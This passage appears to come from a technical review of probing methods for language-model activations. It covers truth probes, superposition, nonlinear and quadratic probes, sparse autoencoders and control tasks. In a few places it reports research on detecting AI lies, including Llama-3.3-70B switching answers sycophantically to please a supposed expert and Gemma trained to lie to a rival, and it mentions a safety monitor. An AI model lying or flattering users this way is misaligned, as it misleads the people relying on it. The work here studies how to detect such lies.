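Imbalance is different, because it can make the labels themselves useless. In one task, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. In the last case every label is the same. Canavan and colleagues score each example by w · D, where D is the difference between its "Yes" and "No" activations after normalisation, which makes D average zero over the training set. If every label is "safe" and the probe has no constant term, the average loss is

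average of log(1 + e^(w · D))

The average of w · D is zero, and because this function curves upwards, its average can't be lower than its value at zero. The loss is therefore lowest when all the weights are zero. The labels give no information about which direction to choose, so the "supervised probe" uses no more information than a random one. For supervised probes trained on a single class, Canavan and colleagues used the test labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true", as they did for random probes.

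Easy-to-hard training avoids the problem because it never uses the imbalanced set. With the 70B model, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the command task. Canavan and colleagues report that no other method exceeded 0.75 when the training set was 99% or 100% safe. They don't say whether "method" includes the labelled ceilings, so the comparison safely shows only that easy-to-hard training beat methods that lack labels for the task. This is also a single result, and with the 8B model the same approach reached only 0.67, while CCS reached about 0.75 on a balanced training set.

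Even balanced training gave low scores on this task. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the work, attributes this partly to prominent irrelevant features such as text length. The choice of layer, made to suit CCS, may also have contributed, and a labelled probe might have scored higher at its own best layer.

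Imbalanced training data did not always hurt the label-free methods. When the maths training set contained only wrong solutions, CCS and PCA probes did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. When it contained only correct solutions, both did much worse. Labels would not have helped a supervised probe in either case, because every example had the same label.

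The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method should give the opinions scores in the middle of the range. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on maths and X is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. The measure is 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 1 when the political scores cluster around the average maths score. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method without labels for the task stayed below 60% on relative confidence. The supervised probe separated the two groups as intended. It had extra help, because its training set marked each opinion with a target of 0.5, so this ceiling reflects knowledge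 of which questions are unanswerable as well as knowledge of the answers.

### Difference-of-means probes

When the test data differs from the training data, even a perfectly fitted probe loses its guarantee. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, identified a specific weakness of logistic regression in this situation and proposed a simpler linear probe. It uses the direction from the average activation of false statements to the average activation of true ones:

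θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This difference-of-means probe, which they call a mass-mean probe, needs labels but no optimisation.

A small example shows why a difference-of-means probe might transfer better than logistic regression. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let f be an unrelated feature, such as the topic, that is equally often +2 or −2. Suppose the activation is (t + 0.6f, 0.8f). Logistic regression learns weights in the ratio 1 to −0.75, which cancel f and leave a score of t, so it makes no errors. The difference-of-means direction is (1, 0), which gives a score of t + 0.6f and the wrong sign for half the statements. Suppose both probes are then applied to a second dataset where the activation is (t, g), and g is a different unrelated feature that is also +2 or −2. The difference-of-means score is now t, which is always right, while the regression score is t − 0.75g, which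 is wrong half the time.

| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 50% |
| Difference of means | 50% | 100% |

The regression is the best linear probe on the training data because it corrects for a distractor there, but the same correction makes it worse on data without the distractor. For data with the distractor, Marks and Tegmark multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within each class. The result is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which gives the same direction as logistic regression when data is unlimited and the activations vary in the same way in both classes. They recommend this correction only when the test data comes from the same distribution as the training data.

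Marks and Tegmark tested the probes on LLaMA-2 models with simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, training on one dataset and testing on the others. Difference-of-means probes were less accurate than logistic regression and CCS on the 7B model, and about as accurate on the 13B and 70B models. The difference was larger when they added each probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements and measured how far its answer moved towards "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as confident as it is for a true statement. For probes trained on cities in the 13B model, the effect was 0.77 with difference of means and 0.13 with logistic regression, even though the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. The direction that best separates the labels may therefore not be the one the model relies on most.

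*How well do truth probes generalise?* makes a larger comparison, of eight ways to find a linear probe. It covers about 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, each trained on one of 18 datasets and tested on all of them. It reports "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy as a percentage of that of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. The probe that generalised best was a difference-of-means probe trained to classify encyclopedia topics, which recovered 92.8% on average. LDA did better than difference of means on its own training distribution and worse elsewhere, as expected from the example above. A *Geometry of Truth* co-author confirmed this pattern in a reply. Apart from LDA, though, the methods differed little, so this isn't strong evidence against logistic regression.

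Recovered accuracy can also mislead. If the best probe on a dataset scores 90%, random guessing, at 50%, recovers 56% of that accuracy. *How well do truth probes generalise?* caps the measure at 100%, so a transferred probe that beat the locally trained one would appear to tie with it.

### Truth probes on new kinds of data

Later findings differ on how far truth probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that logistic regression probes generally fail on new tasks. It also restricts probes to a few activation dimensions and finds that probes transfer better between tasks that share more of those dimensions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results, finding that the direction for affirmative statements aligns more closely with a general truth direction in more capable models.

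Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such findings. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, repeated them with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

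Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred well to one another, but scored about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it ranked most pairs backwards. A single linear probe trained on all the data together roughly matched the best individual probe on each kind. So the activations contained a linear direction that worked on every kind, but training on one kind of truth had not found it. The score of a probe trained on narrow data is therefore not a ceiling on broader test data, because a probe of the same form can score higher there if it is trained on broader data.

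Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes:

similarity = w_A · Σw_B / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect there, a probe whose scores correlate with B's must do well too, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. Calculating the correlation also requires a good probe for the new data, which is unavailable when labels run out.

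*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows in a controlled experiment how badly a supervised probe can do outside its training conditions. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the expected answer always match, so a probe trained only on those trials could learn either one. On rival trials they are opposites. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward to play this game, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A linear probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, but too little data alone would push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than towards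 0.

The second experiment trained both probes only on ally trials. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, fitted a reference probe on the ally trials of one version, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Its AUROC on rival trials was never below 0.875, while probes fitted on each version's own ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On the version where the new probe scored 0.080, the reference probe scored 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

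## How much can a linear probe miss?

With enough labels, a linear probe approaches the best score any linear probe can reach, but a nonlinear function of the same activations might do far better. In the earlier example, the best linear probe could only guess whether a and b were equal, although the activations determined the answer. How often this happens in a language model depends on how the model arranges information.

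### Stored linearly, readable linearly

Much of the research on activations assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is any property of the text, such as being in French. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature has its own direction, while in the weak version some do. Researchers have found exceptions to the strong version, and the weak version is so permissive that an experiment could hardly refute it.

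Neither version settles whether a linear probe can read a given feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is linear representation, which means that the activations are a weighted sum of directions:

y = Wz = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m

Here y is the vector of d activations, z lists the strengths of m features, and w_j, a column of the matrix W, is the direction for feature j. The second claim is linear accessibility, which means that each feature i has a probe vector b_i that recovers its strength, so that b_i · y is close to z_i. Substituting the sum for y gives

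b_i · y = z_i (b_i · w_i) + sum over all other features j of z_j (b_i · w_j)

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, the probe's response to everything else in the text.

If there are no more features than dimensions, and the features' directions are independent, a linear probe can avoid interference completely by being at right angles to every other feature's direction. Logistic regression did this in the earlier comparison with difference of means when it cancelled the distracting topic, and its weights did not point along the truth direction. A probe's vector can therefore differ from the direction in which a model stores a feature, and Garg and colleagues show that the two can be almost perpendicular.

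Superposition makes interference unavoidable. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Take three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each feature has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are present at once. The three directions add up to zero, so a linear probe's responses to them must also add up to zero. If its response to feature 1 is 1, its responses to the other two must total −1.

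Suppose the label is whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5, and each training text contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. The probe vector (1, 0.58) gives a score of z₁ − z₃, where z₁ and z₃ are the strengths of features 1 and 3. These two features never occur together in training, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every training text correctly. But a new text with z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6 scores only 0.3, so the probe misclassifies it as negative. If the strengths are drawn uniformly at random, the probe finds only a quarter of the positive cases among texts with this new pair, and its accuracy on them is 62.5%, down from 100% in training.

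The activations still contain the answer. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions and can be written as a sum of those two in only one way, so a nonlinear decoder given the directions can recover all three strengths exactly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a similar three-feature case. A boundary that is flat in feature space can become bent in activation space, and training data may show only one side of the bend.

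### Sparse recovery

When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many values of z produce the same y. Sparse recovery chooses between them by assuming that few features are present at once. A common method looks for the z that minimises

½ ‖y − Wz‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of z)

The first part penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalises using many features. Given the matrix W, known as the dictionary, the algorithm works like this:

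1. Start with every feature at zero.
2. Subtract the current reconstruction Wz from y, leaving the part that remains unexplained.
3. Measure how well each feature's direction matches that remainder, and adjust the feature's strength accordingly.
4. Shrink all the strengths slightly, setting the smallest to zero.
5. Repeat until the strengths stop changing.

In the three-feature example, suppose features 1 and 2 are both fully present, so y = (0.5, 0.87). The matches in the first round are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Strengths can't be negative, so feature 3 stays at zero. With a negligible penalty and a step size of two thirds, the strengths of features 1 and 2 rise to 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70 over the first three rounds, and to 0.98 after ten. A linear probe along feature 1's direction computes only that feature's first-round match, 0.5. It would get the same value if feature 1 were half present and alone.

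The method needs a dictionary in which different sparse combinations always produce different activations. Random directions meet this condition with high probability if there are enough dimensions.

### How many dimensions each method needs

Let k be the largest number of features present at once. Classical results on sparse recovery show that the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to

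k log(m/k)

Garg and colleagues prove that linear recovery is more demanding. If one fixed set of linear probes must recover every feature, for every possible combination of k features, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to

(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

and growth in proportion to k² log m is enough. Both methods allow the number of features to be exponential in the number of dimensions. The difference is in k, because doubling the number of features present roughly doubles the requirement for sparse recovery and roughly quadruples it for linear probes.

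The k² factor arises because interference adds up across features. If k features are present and the total interference must stay below a tolerance ε, each pair of directions may overlap by at most ε/k. For random directions in d dimensions, the chance that a pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). Setting μ = ε/k and requiring all pairs of the m directions to stay within this limit gives d proportional to k² log m / ε².

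Garg and colleagues derive the lower limit from a table of every probe's response to every feature. Each probe's response must be close to 1 for its own feature and close to 0 for all others. If d, the number of dimensions, is too small, no such table is possible, and some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so a text with exactly k features, all from that group, pushes the probe's error past the tolerance. Adding a constant and an activation function to each probe, as logistic regression does, barely changes the limit.

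Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply the two formulas to a million features, with 100 present at once. Sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two, so it could store all those features without linear probes being able to read them.

These figures were calculated with the unknown constants in both formulas set to 1, so they illustrate growth rates rather than firm requirements. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sparse recovery began to work at a constant of about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The figure for linear recovery is less certain. Garg and colleagues proved their lower limit only for tolerances above √5 × k^1.5 / √m, which is 2.24 in this case. Feature strengths in the proof lie between −1 and 1, so a probe that always outputs 0 is never wrong by more than 1. That is already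 within the tolerance, so the theorem gives no useful lower limit here. For an upper limit, their random construction with a tolerance of 0.5 would need over two million dimensions, which is more than the number of features.

### Worst case and typical case

The quadratic requirement covers every possible combination of features, including the most harmful one for each probe. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead how many dimensions are enough for any given set of k features with high probability, when the directions are random. Some interference is then positive and some negative, and most of it cancels. Without noise, linear recovery of all m features succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

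d ≥ (2k / ε²) × ln(2m / δ)

The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k, as it does in sparse recovery, but the constants still matter. For a million features with 100 present, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, not much less than the worst-case 20,000.

But a researcher with a truth probe wants to read only one feature, not a million. For a single feature, the same reasoning replaces ln(2m/δ) with ln(2/δ), which lowers the requirement to about 4,200.

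| Goal, with a million features and 100 present | Approximate dimensions |
|---|---|
| Sparse recovery, constant set to 1 | 920 |
| Sparse recovery, constant of 2 as in simulations | 1,840 |
| Linear probe for one feature, 99% reliable | 4,200 |
| Linear probes for all features at once, 99% reliable | 15,300 |
| Linear probes for all features and all combinations, constant set to 1 | 20,000 |

Even the figure of 4,200 is conservative. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference from 100 random directions has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096) = 0.16. A probe with its threshold at 0.5 errs only when interference in the wrong direction exceeds 0.5, which is just over three standard deviations and happens about once in 1,500 texts. So if directions were random, superposition alone would rarely cause a truth probe to err on typical inputs.

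Feature directions in real models aren't random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. The resulting interference helps the probe because each feature is evidence for the other, but it can cause errors on unusual combinations such as Christmas in July. The guarantee also assumes that noise is small, and it allows less noise as the number of features grows.

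Experiments are consistent with this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated activations from known features and tested each method on feature combinations missing from training. Sparse recovery with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned from the activations, sparse recovery was 92% accurate for up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more features, it did worse than the linear probe because the learned dictionary was poor.

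On real language models, the gain nearly disappeared. Across eight text-classification datasets, a probe on the recovered features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, averaged 95.79%, while a linear probe on the raw activations averaged 95.62%. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the scores were 92.38% and 92.21%. The test texts were the same kind as the training texts, so they were unlikely to expose a bent boundary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark of natural text holds out particular combinations of concepts for testing. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy a linear probe loses on unusual inputs to real models.

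### Features on circles

Under superposition, each feature still has a direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

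To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features out of a very large set. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations within each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay on a circle in calendar order.

They then tested whether models use these circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B completed prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and Llama 29, and on similar questions about months they got 125 and 143 out of 144. For day number α, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to predict the point

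(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

from the activations, and then replaced the model's position on the circle with that of another day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations.

A straight line across a circle cuts off one unbroken arc. In the plane where the months form a circle, a linear probe could therefore separate December, January and February from the rest, but not the months with 31 days, which are scattered around the circle. To pick those out, it would need information that may well be available in the other few thousand dimensions. Two linear probes, one for each coordinate, recover the full position on the circle. Engels and colleagues describe these features as linear in that they occupy a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that one direction isn't enough.

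Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activations towards the previous day, as if positions between days represented times of day. Gupta and colleagues repeated this on Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times. The activations shifted by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them by similar amounts. Moving the activations part of the way to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Moving them the same distance off the circle, along the difference between activations for late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

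They also measured how sensitive later layers were to small changes at each point around the circle. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and higher between them, which suggests seven separate states. Tens of thousands of excerpts from web text also produced seven clusters with empty space between them. If the states are separate, seven ordinary linear probes, one per day, would miss little of what this circle represents. The time of day varied mainly along a direction almost perpendicular to the circle, where a linear probe could read it too.

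### Products of features

A linear probe fails on "a equals b" because the label depends on the product ab, and a linear probe can't multiply. Neither superposition nor a circle explains this failure. There are infinitely many curved functions a probe could use instead, so a principle for choosing among them would help.

A network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two models with linear output layers and no redundant dimensions give the same scores on all inputs, their final activations are related by an affine change of coordinates (h becomes Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix). A probe family that can read a property in one model should therefore be able to read it in the other.

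Lee and Kondor then ask which probe families stay the same under every such change. They consider finite-dimensional families, in which every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. Apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. For example, replacing x with ax + c turns x² into a²x² + 2acx + c², which is still a weighted sum of x², x and a constant. But rescaling the input of sin x gives sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, and no finite list of functions can produce all of these as weighted sums. Linear probes are the degree-1 family, and quadratic probes are the degree-2 family.

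The theorem doesn't rule out neural-network probes with a fixed number of hidden units. These probes also survive affine changes, because their first layer can absorb such changes. But adding two such networks generally requires a larger network, so they don't form the kind of finite-dimensional family the theorem covers. The symmetry is also proved only for the final layer, while researchers mostly probe middle layers.

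A full quadratic probe on 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor use a smaller version that multiplies two linear scores and adds a linear term:

f(h) = α (v₁ · h + c₁)(v₂ · h + c₂) + linear terms

On an artificial version of the "a equals b" task in 64 dimensions, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and a full quadratic probe had 1.000.

Their language task was subject–verb agreement. A subject and verb agree if both are singular or both plural, so the label is again a product. Lee and Kondor first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the subject and to the verb, which produced 60 scores per pair. They then compared ways of combining those scores in three Pythia models:

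| Model | Linear (AUROC) | Full quadratic (AUROC) | Product of two scores (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The product probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. It also beat the full quadratic probe, although the quadratic family contains every product probe. The full quadratic probe had 1,891 coefficients and fitted its training data almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. A larger family has a higher ceiling, but a probe from it can still score lower when examples are limited.

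The gain is weak evidence that linear probes miss information in the model. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the model never processed them together and could not have represented whether they agreed. Linear probes already gave the grammatical number of each word, and only the comparison between the two words required a nonlinear function. Product probes applied directly to raw activations did 20 to 32 points worse than the version that used the 60 scores.

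A researcher who suspects that a label depends on a product of features can often train a linear probe for each feature. Lee and Kondor describe a safety example in which a monitor should detect both harmful requests that a model fulfils and harmless ones that it refuses, so the label depends on both whether the request is risky and whether the model refuses. Combining the two scores with a product gave an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear combination. Labels are harder to detect when nobody has thought to probe for the features they depend on.

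### Why linear probes usually do well

Researchers often gain little by using nonlinear probes on natural language properties. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 25 models and six languages. For English inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense, linear accuracy was about 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer, and the neural networks did only slightly better. Identifying the word itself became harder in deeper layers, and in Turkish the linear probe's average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. The neural networks' accuracy declined similarly, so using a nonlinear probe didn't recover the information. Even the neural networks' small advantage could come from the probe's own learning rather than from the model.

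*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for relations such as "above" and "left of" in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where linear probes were nearly perfect and matched nonlinear ones. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning left or right several times. Linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but were poor at identifying which way the person finally faced. Neural-network probes led to the same conclusions in preliminary tests.

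Linear probes plausibly work because the model itself has to read its activations, and it does so partly through linear steps. Attention moves information between tokens through linear maps, and the output layer is also linear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues from this that any feature passed through such a step must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The theorem covers only features that a linear function can already decode, so it assumes much of what it explains and doesn't rule out other kinds of features.

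Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the usual linear output layer. In one run, that output network answered about 95% of test questions correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations answered about 20%. The linear probe succeeded in exactly the runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern. So a network whose next step is nonlinear can rely on information that a linear probe mostly misses.

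Ordinary language models have a linear output layer, so this arrangement can't occur at the very end of the model. It could still occur in the middle layers, because each layer's MLP is nonlinear and can use features that no single linear probe could read. Lee and colleagues make the related point that two well-known theoretical explanations of linear structure apply only to the final layer. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a form of sparse recovery, so they could in principle use features packed too densely for linear probes to read.

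The case for linear probes therefore rests mainly on experiments with properties that people can name and label. One apparent exception, in a model of the game Othello, disappeared when researchers changed the labels. For properties like these, a nonlinear probe is worth trying but often adds only a point or two. It is most likely to do much better when the label combines several features or the test data combines familiar features in new ways.

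### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

If models store features in superposition, sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate those features, should give a probe good inputs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those.

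They expected an advantage when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data. With few labels, a choice among 16 meaningful features should be easier to learn than thousands of raw weights. To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who picks whichever of five standard methods, including logistic regression and neural networks, does best on validation data, and then added the autoencoder probes to the options. In ordinary conditions, the researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. Average performance did not improve with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation scores can mislead when labels are wrong or the test data has changed, so in those conditions they compared logistic regression directly with one autoencoder probe, and the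 regression did better overall.

A single autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it responded to the English phrase and not to its French equivalent.

This is good evidence that current autoencoders won't improve on the linear probe's score, but weaker evidence that the model represents nothing more than the probe finds. A standard autoencoder computes each feature with a weighted sum followed by a simple activation function. As Vompa points out, the result of Garg and colleagues implies that this reads hardly more than a linear probe does. In their simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with step-by-step sparse recovery didn't help when they kept the learned dictionary, but using the true dictionary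 gave nearly perfect results.

### Probes that read many tokens

So far, each probe has read a single vector, usually the one at the last token. A text of 100 tokens produces 100 vectors at every layer, and the relevant information may be much easier to read at the token where it first appears. The last vector identifies the whole text in principle, but a linear probe may not be able to read every property of the text from it.

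The simplest remedy is to average the activations over all tokens, as Ying and colleagues did over the model's responses. Averaging dilutes a signal that occurs in only one place. If one token out of 100 has a probe score of 1 and the others have 0, the average is 0.01. Kantamneni and colleagues used a probe that learns where to look:

score = sum over tokens t of a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / sum over tokens s of exp(x_s · q)

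Here x_t is the activation vector at token t. The vector v measures the property, as in a linear probe, and q determines how much weight each token receives. If x_t · q is 6 at the relevant token and 0 at the other 99, that token gets 80% of the weight, and the score rises from 0.01 to 0.80. If q is zero, the probe is a plain average. Because the weights depend on the activations, the probe as a whole isn't linear, but it has only twice as many parameters as a linear probe on one token.

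Kantamneni and colleagues built this probe to check an earlier Anthropic report in which autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Anthropic had used the highest value of each autoencoder feature and each raw activation across the text. Taking the highest value makes sense for a feature that is either present or absent, but works poorly for raw activations, whose individual numbers have no particular meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues restricted both methods to the last token, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the autoencoder probes could use every token, they won on 19.6%. That fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token, through learned weights, so more than half of the apparent wins came from giving only one method access to the whole text.

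## Does a stronger probe read the model or learn the task itself?

A stronger probe may score higher because it finds information that a linear probe misses, or because it does work that the model never did. For prompts of ordinary length, the activations identify the input text. A researcher could therefore attach a second language model to the activations as a "probe", train it to recover the text, and have it answer the question from that text. The score would measure the second model's ability, and the first model might have worked out far less. This difference matters most when someone uses the score as a ceiling on the first model's knowledge.

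Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for grammar and proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. If a probe can tell which word a vector stands for and has memorised each word's usual part of speech, it will label most words correctly even if the model has worked out no grammar.

### Control tasks

In part-of-speech tagging, the task is to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. The control task keeps the same sentences, activations and set of tags, but replaces the correct tags with random ones:

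1. List every distinct word in the training and test sentences.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word, choosing common tags more often so that the mix of labels stays about the same.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same form on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.

The model cannot have learned these tags, because the researchers invented them after it was trained. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorize the tag that goes with it. Since a word has the same tag every time it appears, a probe that can memorize enough tags can do well on new sentences, except on words that were not in its training data. If each example had its own random tag instead, no probe could beat chance on held-out data.

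Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, which gives each distinct word a randomly drawn tag. In the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", "flies" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. If the control task draws "adverb" for "flies", it is tagged as an adverb in both. Suppose a linear probe tags nine of the ten words correctly on the real task and six on the control task. Its selectivity is 90 − 60 = 30 points. A neural-network probe that gets all ten right on the real task and nine on the control task has a selectivity of 100 − 90 = 10 points. The network is more accurate on the real task, but it also learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones.

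Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Because the task involves pairs of words, the simplest probe is bilinear. It multiplies each number in one word's vector by each number in the other's and computes a weighted sum of the products.

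They trained the probes on about 40,000 English sentences, using the first contextual layer of ELMo. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Tags, real | Tags, control | Selectivity | Edges, real | Edges, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tags) or bilinear (edges) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
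| Network, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tags, the neural networks were 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but more than 21 points less selective, so the small gain may well come from the probe. The linear probe also learned enough random tags to score 71.2%. On edges, the larger network scored 4.9 points higher than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might want a network there despite its low selectivity.

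Most of the networks' capacity was unnecessary for tagging. When Hewitt and Liang cut the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, real accuracy fell by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity, as did a well-chosen penalty on large weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe. It had little effect on the networks' selectivity, although it raised the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7.

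In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the network probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network probe picked up the plural ending and the proper name as separate cues and used its extra capacity to combine them itself.

### Networks with random weights

Another check keeps the real labels but replaces the trained model with a network of the same design that has random weights. The researcher runs the same sentences through this network and trains the same probe. If the score barely drops, the original model's training contributed little to the probe's score.

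Hewitt and Liang ran a version of this on ELMo, keeping its trained word vectors but leaving the part that combines words with their context untrained. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained part, 97.2% on trained ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on the untrained part and 97.0% on the trained second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's training on context had added nothing by the second layer.

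The linear probe's selectivity distinguished these cases, at 20.6 on the untrained version, 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that words are easy to identify in the untrained version and harder to identify in the second layer, so a probe on the second layer has to rely on something other than a memorised word list. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the second layer represents grammar better. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 on the control task, so the whole rise in selectivity came from the control task getting harder.

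### Is there a difference between reading and learning?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in terms of information, there is "no difference" between a model encoding a property and a probe learning it. If a probe predicts the labels of held-out examples, the activations contain enough information to predict them, however much the probe had to learn.

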